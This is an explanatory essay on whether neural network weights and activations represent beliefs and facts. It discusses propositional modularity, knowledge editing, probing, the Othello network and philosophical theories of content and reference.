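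A useful test of whether a weight is explicit is whether it gets into the activations, where later layers can respond to it. Being fetched from memory is a less useful test, because the computer running the network fetches the instructions for multiplying and adding as well as the weights, and those instructions aren't about dogs.

The weights in a language model's table of word vectors pass this test easily, because the model copies them straight into its activations. The setter neuron's −1 fails, because it only affects a total and never appears in an activation. The outgoing weights of a neuron inside a transformer block are an intermediate case, because the block copies them into the activations scaled by the neuron's activation, which depends on the input. If the neuron's activation is 2 and its outgoing weights are (0.3, −0.1, 0.5), the block adds (0.6, −0.2, 1) to the residual stream.

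### Sixteen propositions and one more

In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) used two tiny networks to argue that tacit storage could threaten the idea of belief. They trained Network A to judge 16 propositions, of which 10 were true ("Dogs have fur") and six were false ("Fish have legs"). It had 16 inputs, four neurons in the middle and one output, so it had 68 weights. After training, its output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. It also correctly accepted "Cats have legs" and rejected "Cats have scales", which weren't in the training set.

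Network B was trained in the same way, but with "Fish have eggs" added. The two networks' weights differed in many places, and no part of Network B could be identified as the new proposition. Each proposition depended on many weights, each of which also helped with many other propositions.

Ramsey and colleagues argue that common sense treats beliefs very differently. They call its assumptions propositional modularity, meaning that beliefs are separate states, that each has a content, and that each can cause thoughts and actions. For example, Henry can wake from a nap having forgotten only that his car keys are in the refrigerator. Inspector Clouseau may believe both that the village hotel is closed and that the morning train isn't running. He could infer from either belief that the butler is lying, but on the common-sense view there is still a fact about which one he used.

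Their argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Beliefs, as common sense conceives of them, are propositionally modular.
2. Networks like A and B have no propositionally modular states.
3. If such networks are the best account of human memory, human memory has no such states either.
4. States that lack propositional modularity are too different from beliefs to count as beliefs.

The conclusion is that if such networks are the best account of human memory, nobody has beliefs. Ramsey and colleagues don't claim that they are, and expected critics of neural networks, such as Fodor and Pylyshyn, to welcome the argument. They also acknowledge that steps like the fourth require judgement. Astronomers who rejected Ptolemy's theory concluded that he had been wrong about the planets, but chemists who rejected the theory of phlogiston concluded that there was no phlogiston.

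The comparison between A and B supports the second premise less than it seems to, because networks that have learned the same things can differ widely. In *Items or Relations*, Krause and Reimann (2024) trained networks with nine weights and no cut-off to reproduce two lists, (1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0). Training produced the grid on the left when every weight started at 0 and the grid on the right when every weight started at 1.

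$$\begin{pmatrix}0.67&0.33&0.33\\0.33&0.67&-0.33\\0.33&-0.33&0.67\end{pmatrix}\qquad\begin{pmatrix}0.33&0.67&0.67\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Both grids reproduce both lists perfectly, yet all nine weights differ. If Networks A and B started from different weights, their final weights would probably have differed in many places even if Network B had not been trained on the extra proposition, "Fish have eggs". A fairer test would be to train a copy of Network A on that proposition and see which weights changed.

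### Whether beliefs need their own weights

Ramsey and colleagues consider the objection that the propositions might have separate codes that are hard to see. For example, a word processor can scatter a sentence across a computer's memory and still delete that sentence alone. They concede that such a code would seriously undermine their argument, but say their critics have to show that one is likely.

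Another suggestion is that the belief that dogs have fur is the pattern of activation that Network A produces when someone presents "Dogs have fur". Ramsey, Stich and Garon reply that beliefs last longer than activations. You have probably believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, mostly without thinking about it. A disposition to produce the pattern would last, but they argue that dispositions differ from beliefs in another way. One of Clouseau's beliefs can be at work while another is idle, but this can't happen with two of the network's dispositions, because both involve the same weights.

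Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, objects that they never show why a representation needs its own part of the network to have effects. She compares beliefs to the gene for sickle-cell anaemia, which is a single unit with a distinct effect in genetics even if the chemistry behind it forms no natural unit. (Biochemists had in fact traced the disease to a single change in haemoglobin decades earlier, but her general point doesn't depend on the example.)

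Egan also notes that symbolic theories can't claim that every belief is stored explicitly. You presumably believed that 7,001 is greater than 7,000 before you read this sentence, but your brain probably didn't have a separate entry for it. Defenders of these theories treat such tacit beliefs as dispositions, so Ramsey and colleagues can't object to networks merely for having them.

A state can clearly be a cause even when it is spread out. Clouseau's case also requires one belief to have an effect while the other has none. A small invented example shows that this is possible even for facts stored in all the same weights.

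Suppose four weights turn a code for a landmark into a code for a city. The Eiffel Tower is (0.6, 0.8), the Colosseum is (0.8, −0.6), Paris is (1, 1) and Rome is (1, −1). Multiplying each city by its landmark, as in a tensor product, gives one grid per fact, and the weights are the sum:

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.8\\0.6&0.8\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0.8&-0.6\\-0.8&0.6\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1.4&0.2\\-0.2&1.4\end{pmatrix}$$

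Multiplying the weights by the Eiffel Tower's code gives (1, 1), or Paris. The Colosseum's grid contributes nothing to this answer, because the two landmarks' codes are at right angles. To move the Eiffel Tower to Rome, we replace its grid with the product of Rome and the Eiffel Tower:

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.8\\-0.6&-0.8\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0.8&-0.6\\-0.8&0.6\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1.4&0.2\\-1.4&-0.2\end{pmatrix}$$

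Both weights in the bottom row have changed, and both help to produce the Colosseum's answer, but that answer is still (1, −1). Each fact can therefore be active, idle or replaced independently of the other, even though no weight stores only one of them. If the landmarks' codes overlapped, the same edit would also change the Colosseum's answer.

### Editing facts in language models

In the early 2020s, several research groups looked for facts in the weights of trained transformers. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Mor Geva and coauthors (2021) compared a feed-forward block to a memory in which each neuron's incoming weights are a key and its outgoing weights are a value. When the text matches the key, the neuron activates and the block adds the value to the residual stream. People who examined 160 neurons found at least one text pattern that activated each neuron,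 and an average of about 3.6. The top-ranked word for a whole block usually matched none of the top-ranked words for its individual values, so the block's contribution was typically a mixture of many entries.

Damai Dai and coauthors (2022) searched BERT for "knowledge neurons", the neurons that contributed most to filling in a particular fact across several wordings. They found about four per fact. Setting these neurons to zero reduced the probability of the right answer by about 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by about 31%. These effects are real, but much smaller than you would expect if the fact were stored only in those neurons.

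In the same year, Kevin Meng and coauthors described a way to edit a single fact. They gave a GPT model a sentence such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", added random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", and restored the original activations one place at a time. Restoring the middle layers at the last word-piece of the name did the most to bring back the answer "Seattle". They then changed the outgoing weights of one middle block, much like the four weights above, choosing the change that would disturb other keys least. In their best-known example, the edited model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome across differently worded passages.

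This looks like the separate code that Ramsey and colleagues thought unlikely. But Peter Hase and coauthors (2023) found that the layer where restoring activations worked best was almost no guide to which layer was best to edit. Edits often succeeded in layers where restoring activations had little effect. A successful edit therefore shows that new weights there can override the old answer, but the old fact may still be stored somewhere else, or in several places.

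Jingcheng Niu and coauthors (2024) doubted that such weights store facts. They used the same methods to find and edit neurons for grammatical choices, such as whether a noun takes "this" or "these", and got results much like those for facts. They also found that edits to facts often failed to carry over to synonyms or to the same relation stated in reverse. They argued that the weights hold patterns of word use that don't amount to knowledge.

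Their tests are a good standard for belief, because changing one belief normally changes others. Egan points out that if Henry forgets that he unplugged the phone, he also forgets that he unplugged something. If an edited model places the Eiffel Tower in Rome but omits it from a list of Rome's landmarks, the edit hasn't changed what the model believes about the tower, if it believes anything. But people also fail to draw obvious conclusions, so a few such failures wouldn't prove that the model has no belief. These experiments show that parts of a network's behaviour can be changed almost one fact at a time, but not that each fact has its own place in the weights.

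### Codes in the signs of weights

More recent work starts from a network's weights and tries to recover what it computes, instead of starting from a fact and looking for its location. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, look mainly at whether each weight is positive, negative or zero. They propose that networks use feature channel coding, in which the inputs to a combined feature have positive weights to the same set of neurons, and each of those neurons computes the combination.

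Suppose a layer has to detect texts that are both French and legal, and texts that are both German and musical. The table gives made-up weights for three neurons, each with a threshold of 1.

| Input | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Legal | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| German | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Musical | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A French legal text gives (1, 1, 0), and a German musical text gives (0, 1, 1). A French musical text gives (0, 1, 0), which matches neither code. Neuron 2 is polysemantic and can't distinguish the three texts by itself. But anyone who knows what the inputs stand for can see from the weights, without running the network, that "French" and "legal" share neurons 1 and 2.

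The codes interfere with each other. A French legal text about music gives the activations (1, 2, 0). If a later neuron meant to detect German texts about music added the activations of neurons 2 and 3 and subtracted a threshold of 1, it would wrongly activate. Adler and colleagues argue that such errors stay small if the codes overlap little, but that only a limited number of codes fit into a layer. In their networks, accuracy broke down when the formula became too complicated for the codes to fit.

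They found these codes in small networks trained in the ordinary way, most with a single hidden layer. The codes appeared much more often than chance would predict. For some logical formulas and a simple one-dimensional vision task, the researchers could read the whole computation from the weights. This is strong evidence that weights can have a legible structure even when single neurons don't. But the researchers had chosen the formula, and each input stood for a known variable. In the middle of a language model, a layer's inputs are activations that themselves need interpreting. The work on deeper networks is still preliminary.

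### Splitting weights into pieces

Parameter decomposition needs no list of known inputs. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) splits each grid of weights into a sum of simple grids, each the product of two lists of numbers, like the grids for the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. Each piece reads the incoming activations along one direction and writes to the next activations along another. The method recovered the right pieces in toy networks whose workings the researchers knew. An earlier version needed too much memory for larger networks, because each piece took up as much as the whole network.

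In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues applied an improved method to a language model that is tiny by current standards, with four layers and 67 million weights. The method trains the pieces to meet several conditions.

1. Together with a small remainder, the pieces add up to the model's actual weights.
2. As few pieces as possible matter for any given position in the text.
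3. Removing any combination of the other pieces, wholly or partly, leaves the output almost unchanged.
4. Each piece matters on as few inputs as possible, which discourages merging unrelated pieces.

The third condition is the strictest, because two pieces might have opposite effects that cancel, so that removing both would do no harm but removing only one would. Training therefore includes a search for the combination of supposedly unimportant pieces whose removal does the most damage.

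The model ended up using about 10,000 pieces, of which about 205 mattered at a typical position. Making eight times as many pieces available hardly changed the number used, whereas larger sparse autoencoders tend to find more and narrower features. This makes it more plausible that the pieces reflect the network rather than how many someone chose to make available.

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues traced two main routes to this prediction. One carries the information that the princess is female from the word "princess" to the word "lost", and the other raises the scores of pronouns in response to the verb. Removing one part of the first route changed the model's top prediction to "his".

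Six pieces were enough to give "her" a probability of 0.895, but they leave out most of what the model does to produce the word, so they shouldn't be taken as the model's knowledge about princesses and pronouns. When the search chose which of the remaining pieces to remove, the probability fell below 0.0005. With a set of 150 pieces, it fell only to 0.443.

The researchers also hand-edited one piece that responded to the first character of an emoticon, changing its output so that the model would complete emoticons as surprised faces. The edit worked, but they had deliberately picked an easy case, and ordinary retraining on 947 examples did better with fewer side effects.

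The decomposition is also incomplete. When the researchers kept only the pieces that mattered at each position, the model predicted text about as well as it had after roughly a tenth of its training. A longer search for damaging removals could still find some that changed its output drastically. Some pieces seem to do several things. One on the princess route responds to women's names and, apparently, to scientific text.

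Even so, these results weaken the claim that shared weights can't have separately active parts. The piece that carries "female" matters for the princess but is absent from the set of pieces for "The prince lost his crown", much as one of Clouseau's beliefs can be active while the other is idle. The pieces are somewhat modular, but not propositionally modular, because none corresponds to a whole proposition such as "the princess is female".

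### One weight, a group of weights or the whole network

A single weight rarely stands for anything by itself. The setter neuron's −1 concerns snouts only because it connects a snout detector to a setter detector, and its size is partly arbitrary. Doubling the neuron's incoming weights and its threshold doubles every activation, and halving its outgoing weights cancels the change. The −1 becomes −2, but the network classifies every photograph as before. The weight stays negative, which is a good reason to look first at whether weights are positive or negative, as Adler and colleagues do. Sparse-weight transformers come closest to having individually meaningful weights, but most of their weights still lack a reliable short description.

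In the grids that reproduce two lists, the constant features are relations between weights. For example, the first two weights in the top row always add up to 1. Krause and Reimann also argue that the weights represent a relation between the training lists, that swapping the last two numbers turns one list into the other. This claim is too strong for any single grid, because any grid that reproduces both lists has the same general form, and the grids that started from random weights were exactly symmetrical only when averaged.

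Groups of weights are better candidates for signs than single weights, especially a group that reads one direction in the activations and writes another. Its content would be a rule, such as "if the person is female, raise the score for 'her'". The network represents this rule tacitly, because no other part reads the rule itself, although the direction that the group writes does appear in the activations. The rule's content also depends on the directions it connects, so if the direction it reads didn't stand for "female", the rule wouldn't be about women.

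A network's weights, taken as a whole, most clearly encode what the network does. In *Additive Analogies Reveal Compositional Structure in Neural Network Weights*, Tenenbaum and McCoy (2025) treated all of a network's weights as one long vector. They made networks with new functions by adding and subtracting these vectors, as in the word-vector analogy that leads from "king" to "queen". This is evidence that whole sets of weights have systematic structure, but a function alone isn't a claim about the world. In Network A, every proposition goes through the same four neurons, so it may be impossible to say anything more specific than that the whole network encodes all 16 propositions.

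## From carrying information to having a meaning

The content of a group of weights depends on what the directions it connects stand for, so explaining that content requires explaining what gives activations theirs. Correlation with something isn't enough to make an activation stand for it. Philosophers have proposed further conditions, and researchers can test some of them.

### Three conditions and three experiments

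*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) sets out three conditions for a pattern of activations to represent a property, such as whether a noun is singular or plural. The activations must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform its task, and the activations must be able to misrepresent the property. Harding takes these conditions from the philosophy of cognitive science and matches each to an experiment.

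| Condition | Experiment | Supporting result |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Train a probe on the activations | The probe predicts the property on new inputs |
| Use | Remove the information about the property and leave the rest alone | The output gets worse in the expected way |
| Misrepresentation | Take an input the system gets wrong, and change the activations to fit the true value | The output improves in the expected way |

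The output has to change in the expected way, because an answer can get worse for other reasons. Suppose a model is given "The man with the children" and assigns "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. Removing the information about whether the subject is singular or plural should bring both close to 50%. If the model instead assigned 99% to "was" and 1% to "were", its answer might be worse, but it would still favor the singular verb.

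The intervention also has to leave other information intact. To choose the verb, the model may need information about which noun is the subject as well as whether that noun is singular. If removing the information about number also scrambles the information about the subject, a wrong verb is only weak evidence that the model uses information about number. Nobody can check every other property, so Harding recommends checking as many plausible ones as possible.

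Her example for the third condition is the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room". Suppose BERT labels it ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that BERT is treating "waltzes" as a verb. Changing the activations so that probes classify the word as a noun should then make BERT more likely to label the sentence grammatical. If it doesn't, those activations weren't the source of the mistake.

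Baker and colleagues describe a person wearing glasses that flip the image, who reaches to the left for an object on the right. Each location still produces its own pattern in the person's visual system, so the patterns carry as much information as before. The amount of information therefore can't explain mistakes like this, which come from the relation between the patterns and what the person does with them.

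Harding's conditions apply relative to a task that the researcher specifies. *Representation in large language models* argues that a general account of representation should not depend on a task specified in this way. This dependence does little harm in an experiment on one network doing one task, but it matters when we ask whether a network's states are about the world.

### What a successful probe shows

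A probe's success sets a lower limit on how much information the activations carry. If half of all subjects are plural, someone who knows nothing about a sentence has one bit of uncertainty about its subject's number. If a probe's average error on new sentences, also measured in bits, is 0.2, the activations must remove at least 0.8 bits of that uncertainty:

$$I(Z;h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h) \geq 1 - 0.2 = 0.8$$

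Here $Z$ is the subject's number, $h$ is the activations, and $H$ measures uncertainty.

However, the probe may have learned the task on its own. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that if the activations distinguish all the inputs, a powerful enough probe can learn any way of labelling them. They therefore gave their probes a second, meaningless task. They assigned each word one of 45 labels at random and used the same label wherever the word occurred, so "dog" might always have label 7. The language model couldn't have encoded these labels, so a probe could succeed only by memorising which word had which label.

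They tested probes on ELMo, a 2018 language model.

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| With one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes identify parts of speech equally well, but the second is almost as accurate on random labels. Its 97.3% accuracy on parts of speech is therefore weak evidence that ELMo encodes them in a convenient form. Reducing its hidden layer from 1,000 neurons to 10 barely changed that accuracy (97.2%) but cut its accuracy on random labels to 80.6%.

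The control task can also change which layer looks best. Probes identified parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2% against 96.6%). But the gap between accuracy on real labels and accuracy on random ones was larger for the second layer (31.4 points against 26.0). The first layer may just make words easier to identify, which helps a probe memorise their labels.

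Random labels aren't a perfect control, though. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that they remove the ambiguity of real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but its random label is always the same, so a probe does best on the control task by memorising each word's label. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on random labels dropped substantially when the probes read a model with random weights instead of a trained one. That accuracy must therefore depend partly on the activations, so a small difference in accuracy between the two tasks doesn't prove that success on the real task came entirely from the probe's own training.

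Even a probe that passes every control meets only the first condition. Suppose the activation along a direction is 1 for plural subjects and 0 for singular ones, but every later weight on that direction is 0. A linear probe will identify the subject's number correctly every time, yet removing the direction will not change the network's output.

### The board inside an Othello network

One of the best-known arguments that a network uses what a probe finds comes from a network that plays the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board, and each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer to continue lists of moves, each written only as the name of a tile. They did not give it a board or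 the rules.

After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, the network made an illegal top prediction only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To rule out memorisation, the researchers chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any games that began with it. That copy's error rate was still 0.02%.

They then trained probes to tell whether each tile was empty, black or white. At the best layer, a probe with a hidden layer was wrong about 1.7% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time at every layer.

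To test whether the network uses its encoding of the board, the researchers changed the activations until the probe classified one disc as the opposite colour. They repeated this at each later layer, because the unaltered activations would otherwise have restored some of the original information. They then checked whether the network's predictions fitted the altered board. Flipping one disc makes some moves legal and others illegal, so the theory predicts specific changes. Li and colleagues conclude that the encoding affects the network's predictions and can be used to control them.

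The poor results of the linear probes turned out to depend on what the researchers had trained the probes to find. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) shows that the network encodes discs as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player about to move. Suppose one reading is 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and another is 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is.

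| Disc | Player to move | Colour of disc |
|---|---|---|
| Mine (1) | Black (1) | Black |
| Yours (−1) | Black (1) | White |
| Mine (1) | White (−1) | White |
| Yours (−1) | White (−1) | Black |

The disc is black when the product of the two readings is 1. Comparing a weighted sum of the readings with a threshold can't pick out the black discs, but comparing the first reading alone with a threshold picks out the discs that are "mine". Once the researchers had the right description, they could change the network's moves by adding vectors to its activations. Besides being more convenient, "mine" is the better label because which moves are legal depends on whose turn it is.

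In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game, including versions of Mistral and Llama 2. They found that all seven learned the board's layout and encoded it in similar ways. This is further evidence for Harding's first condition, while the evidence for the second comes from the interventions.

The third condition could be tested on Li and colleagues' other network, which they trained on a much smaller set of championship games. Its top prediction was an illegal move 5.17% of the time. If a probe shows that a disc is encoded incorrectly in the activations in some of those cases, and correcting the activations makes the network predict a legal move, the network was probably misrepresenting the board.

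But someone could still deny that any state was false. In their paper on computational explanation, Geiger and colleagues consider a network that almost always follows a simple procedure but goes wrong on one pair of objects. A more complicated procedure that includes this exception describes the network perfectly. Under that description, the network made no internal mistake, because it followed the exception. To say that it misrepresented the objects, we have to prefer the simpler description even though it fits slightly worse.

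Geiger and colleagues suggest two possible reasons for that preference. Simpler procedures may predict behaviour better in new cases, or the network may be part of a larger system that treats the network's answer as an error and tends to correct it.

### A dog neuron that fires for some horses

The same difficulty arises for single neurons. Suppose a neuron in an image classifier fires for all dogs and also for horses in poor light. In a set of photographs with 100 dogs and 10 dimly lit horses, it fires 110 times. Ten of those activations are false if they mean "dog", but none are false if they mean "dog or dimly lit horse".

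Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem. If a state meant whatever it correlated with best, we could always add its apparent mistakes to its meaning, and then no state could be false. Interventions don't solve this problem, for the same reason as with the setter neuron and the red fox.

A related problem is that a brain state that correlates with a dog also correlates with the causes between the dog and the brain. *The Concept of Representation in ML* notes that these include the light the dog reflects and the image on the retina. Something therefore has to explain why the state is about the dog rather than the light.

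Fred Dretske's first answer, in 1981, relied on a learning period. While a teacher is correcting someone who is learning to recognise dogs, the state comes to carry the information that a dog is present. That information becomes the state's content, so later responses to horses can be errors. Fodor objected that a dimly lit horse would have caused the same response if it had appeared during the learning period, so the state never carried exactly that information.

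By 1988 Dretske had given function a larger role in his account. A state represents what it has the function of indicating, and it gains this function when learning connects it to behaviour because of what it indicates. This fits a classifier quite well. To simplify, suppose the weight from the neuron to the "dog" score starts at zero, and that in training each dog photograph raises it by 0.01 and each dimly lit horse, labelled "horse", lowers it by 0.01. After 100 dogs and 10 horses, the weight is 0.9. The neuron has this connection because it fires for dogs and despite firing for some horses, which is a good reason to call its responses to horses false alarms.

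Ruth Millikan instead defines a state's content in terms of whatever uses the state. On her account, the content is the condition that must hold for the user to succeed in the way that explains why that user exists. The standard example is a frog that snaps at small dark moving things, most of which are flies. Its ancestors survived because they swallowed food, so Millikan would say that the signal triggering the snap means food and is false when the moving thing is a lead pellet.

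Karen Neander agreed that function fixes content but disagreed about what the content is. She argued that the signal means something like "small, dark and moving", because the frog's visual system has the function of responding to things like that. On her view, the signal is true of the pellet, and the frog has been unlucky. As Harding notes, defenders of such views usually deny that an unhelpful environment can make a representation false. Neander's approach might give the classifier's neuron the content "dog-shaped outline", which could be true of a horse in poor light.

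Nicholas Shea's account puts more weight on explaining success. A system has what he calls a task function if it reliably produces some outcome and a process such as evolution or learning has stabilised that behaviour. A state of the system represents a condition if the correlation between the two explains how the system achieves the outcome. The classifier succeeds because the neuron correlates with dogs. Changing the condition to "dog or dimly lit horse" makes the correlation stronger but the explanation worse, because the neuron's response to horses only causes mistakes.

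### Whether training supplies a function

Training is a good candidate for the process these theories need, since it keeps weights because of their effects on performance. Harding observes that the task is easier to specify for a trained network than for an animal, because engineers write down the measure of success. But this measure may not be the one we want. A classifier is rewarded for matching labels, so if annotators had labelled all the wolves "dog", training would have strengthened the connection when the neuron fired for wolves. The neuron's function might therefore be to indicate what annotators would call a dog, and we can't distinguish this from indicating dogs if all the labels are accurate.

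A language model first learns to predict text and then goes through further training, often called tuning, with a different objective. It can also learn a new task from a few examples in a prompt, without any change to its weights. Harding leaves open whether learning from a prompt can give a state a function.

Another objection, raised earlier, is that the function belongs to the people who trained the network. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* compares a thermometer with a rock. Both carry information about temperature, but only the thermometer seems to have the function of showing it, and it may have that function only for the people who read it. The objection isn't decisive, because most of these theories let evolution produce functions even though it has no purposes. Whether something has a function therefore depends on how selection works, not on whether somebody wanted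 the result.

*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (Wu, 2026) discusses a stricter kind of representation, in which a mistake must count as a failure within the system's own organisation, not just to an observer. The finished classifier would probably fail this test, because no part of it registers the horse as a mistake. A program outside the network computed the error and corrected the weights during training, but it has since stopped. Wu also argues that Dretske's learning period assumes too much, because a system can learn to use an indicator only if it already has the right causal organisation. This seems less worrying for artificial networks, since engineers can describe and build that organisation without mentioning content.

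Donald Davidson's Swampman illustrates an awkward consequence of accounts based on history. Lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces an exact copy of a person. The copy behaves just like the original but has no history of evolution or learning, so its states apparently mean nothing. The equivalent for networks would be a set of random weights that happened to match those of a trained classifier. (A deliberate copy is different, because its weights result from the original's training.) Shea accepts that Swampman has no settled content at first, but thinks he would acquire some as he interacted with the world and learned from feedback. The random network could do the same only if someone trained it further.

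Training therefore gives a fairly good reason to call the response to horses an error, but a much weaker reason to say that the neuron is about dogs rather than labels or outlines.

### The detector objection

William Ramsey, who co-wrote the argument that networks might have no beliefs, thinks that detectors aren't representations. In *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), he asks what a state has to do for calling it a representation to tell us anything. A detector responds to a condition and causes something else to happen. A gun's firing pin also does this, because it responds to the trigger and sets off the cartridge, but it doesn't represent the trigger.

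Being able to fail at a function is not enough to make something a representation. A firing pin has a function, but if it strikes when nobody has pulled the trigger, we say that the gun has malfunctioned, not that the pin has made a false report about the trigger. A defender could say that the dog neuron can be wrong because it has the function of indicating dogs, but the setter neuron in a simple classifier looks rather like a firing pin.

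Ramsey is more sympathetic to internal maps and models, in which relations between the parts match relations between the things they stand for. The Othello network is a better candidate for such a map or model. Whether a move is legal depends on a line of discs, such as two of "yours" followed by one of "mine", so the network has to combine its readings for many tiles in a way that matches the arrangement of the board. But the evidence doesn't show that the network always works from the whole board. *Emergent Linear Representations* found hints of several circuits for predicting legal moves near the end of the game.

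Romain Brette's *Is Coding a Relevant Metaphor for the Brain?* (2019) criticises the common habit in neuroscience of saying that a neuron encodes a property of a stimulus because its firing varies when experimenters vary that property alone. Experimenters can infer the property from the firing because they know what they kept constant, but the rest of the brain doesn't have that information.

Suppose a neuron's activation is the tilt of a line, in degrees, multiplied by the line's contrast. In an experiment where the contrast is always 1, an activation of 20 means a tilt of 20 degrees. Outside the experiment, a tilt of 40 degrees with a contrast of 0.5 also produces 20. A later neuron that receives only this number can't recover the tilt. Brette thinks it is better to describe neurons as acting on one another and on the body than as sending coded messages.

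The first part of this criticism applies to many probes, and to labels based on a narrow collection of text, like the ones that made BERT's neuron 221 seem to be about songs. It applies less to the Othello interventions, because the network's own later layers had to respond to the changed activations.

The second part raises the question of why we should talk about content when the arithmetic already gives a complete causal account. Harding answers that we learn very little from that account about how the system handles properties such as number or part of speech. A label is worth using if it helps us predict something that would be hard to see from the arithmetic. The label "this disc is mine" helps us predict which moves the network will make after an intervention, but calling the firing pin a representation of the trigger doesn't help us predict anything more.

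### Reference to the world

A state could meet all three of Harding's conditions for the property "noun" without being about anything outside language. She specifies the task partly to avoid the question of whether a model's states refer to the world.

Stevan Harnad gave this question its usual form in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990). Someone who tries to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary will go from one string of meaningless characters to another. Harnad proposed that basic symbols get their meaning from a connection to categories that the system can recognise with its senses, and that neural networks could provide this connection. A system that can recognise horses and stripes could then learn "zebra" from a description. On this proposal, a dog neuron that responds to photographs would help provide the connection, while a model trained only on text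 is more like the person with the dictionary.

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) that a system trained only on the form of language can't learn meaning, which they define as the relation between form and what speakers intend to communicate. In their thought experiment, two people on separate islands send messages through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable, learns to predict the replies, and then takes one person's place. It can manage small talk, but when the other person is facing a bear and asks how to defend herself with some sticks, it doesn't know what she means.

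The Othello network is a partial counterexample, since it learned from only tile names and still encoded a board it had never seen. However, a list of Othello moves completely determines the state of the board, whereas a text about dogs leaves out a great deal about dogs. The network also recovered the structure of the board, but the moves don't determine what the board is made of. If the same lists had come from a panel of lights that switched one another on and off in the same pattern, training would have produced the same network.

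Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued in *Meaning without Reference in Large Language Models* (2022) that structure may be most of what meaning requires. On their view, a state gets its content from its role, that is, its relations to other states. This works well for words such as "unicorn", which have a meaning but refer to nothing. Harding points out that the approach needs an addition if states are to be about the world. Either something else must fix reference, or the roles must extend outside the model.

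Hilary Putnam imagined a distant planet with a liquid that looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical composition, and whose inhabitants call it "water". Suppose that planet and Earth produced exactly the same text. The same training would then give two models with identical weights, and so with identical internal roles, even though Earth's texts are about water and the other planet's are about a different substance. If the models' states also refer to different liquids, their internal roles can't explain that difference.

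In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024), Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen draw on the idea that a word's history in a community of speakers can fix what it refers to. Someone who can't tell an elm from a beech can still use "elm" to talk about elms, because other speakers have connected the word to the tree. A language model's words might refer in the same way if the model counts as a member of the community, which is disputed. The argument is about the words a model produces, so if it succeeds, the printed word "Paris" could refer to the city even if no neuron did.

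In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière ask the same question about a model's internal vectors. According to Harding, they agree that roles alone can't fix reference and hold that the model's task has to involve the world. They suggest that tuning can give models such tasks. For example, if people reward a model for true answers about Paris, the states that lead to those answers could acquire the function of carrying information about the city.

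This is Shea's kind of answer, and it faces the earlier difficulty with labels. People reward the answers they believe. If most of them think Sydney is the capital of Australia, tuning will favour "Sydney", and the relevant function will look more like tracking opinion than tracking facts about Australia. The case for reference would be stronger if success didn't depend on anyone's opinion, as when a robot has to pick up a cup.

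We can't use a neuron's selectivity to decide between these views. Suppose a neuron fires for every passage about Paris, in any language, and for nothing else. On each view, we would need some further fact to determine whether the neuron means Paris.

| View | What else matters |
|---|---|
| Bender and Koller | Whether the model learned from more than the form of language |
| Piantadosi and Hill | How the neuron relates to states for France, cities and so on |
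| Mandelkern and Linzen | Whether the model belongs to a community that uses "Paris" for the city |
| Coelho Mollo and Millière | Whether training gave the neuron a function that depends on the city |

The neuron could fire on the same passages whichever of these facts were true. Its selectivity is good evidence that it has more to do with Paris than with London, but it isn't good evidence that the neuron is about the city rather than a pattern in text.

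### From concepts to propositions

Even if the neuron does refer to Paris, it doesn't express a claim that could be true or false, as the sentence "Paris is in France" does. David Chalmers bases *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) on this distinction, arguing that researchers should look for propositional attitudes, such as believing or wanting something to be the case, as well as for concepts. One of his long-term goals is "thought logging", which would keep a running list of the propositions that a system believes, wants or considers.

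This is consistent with the claim that a dog neuron's activation can be false of a horse. In a classifier, the situation supplies the rest of the proposition, so the activation can mean "there is a dog in this photograph". In the same way, a "Paris" neuron in a language model could mean at most "this text is about Paris", which is a claim about the text.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) lists as an open question how vehicles for objects and properties combine into vehicles for facts. A list of active features such as "Paris", "Rome" and "north of" wouldn't be enough to represent a fact, because it leaves out which city is north of the other. This is known as the binding problem. The paper also warns that researchers use "feature" both for a direction in a network and for the property it encodes, which makes the question harder to state.

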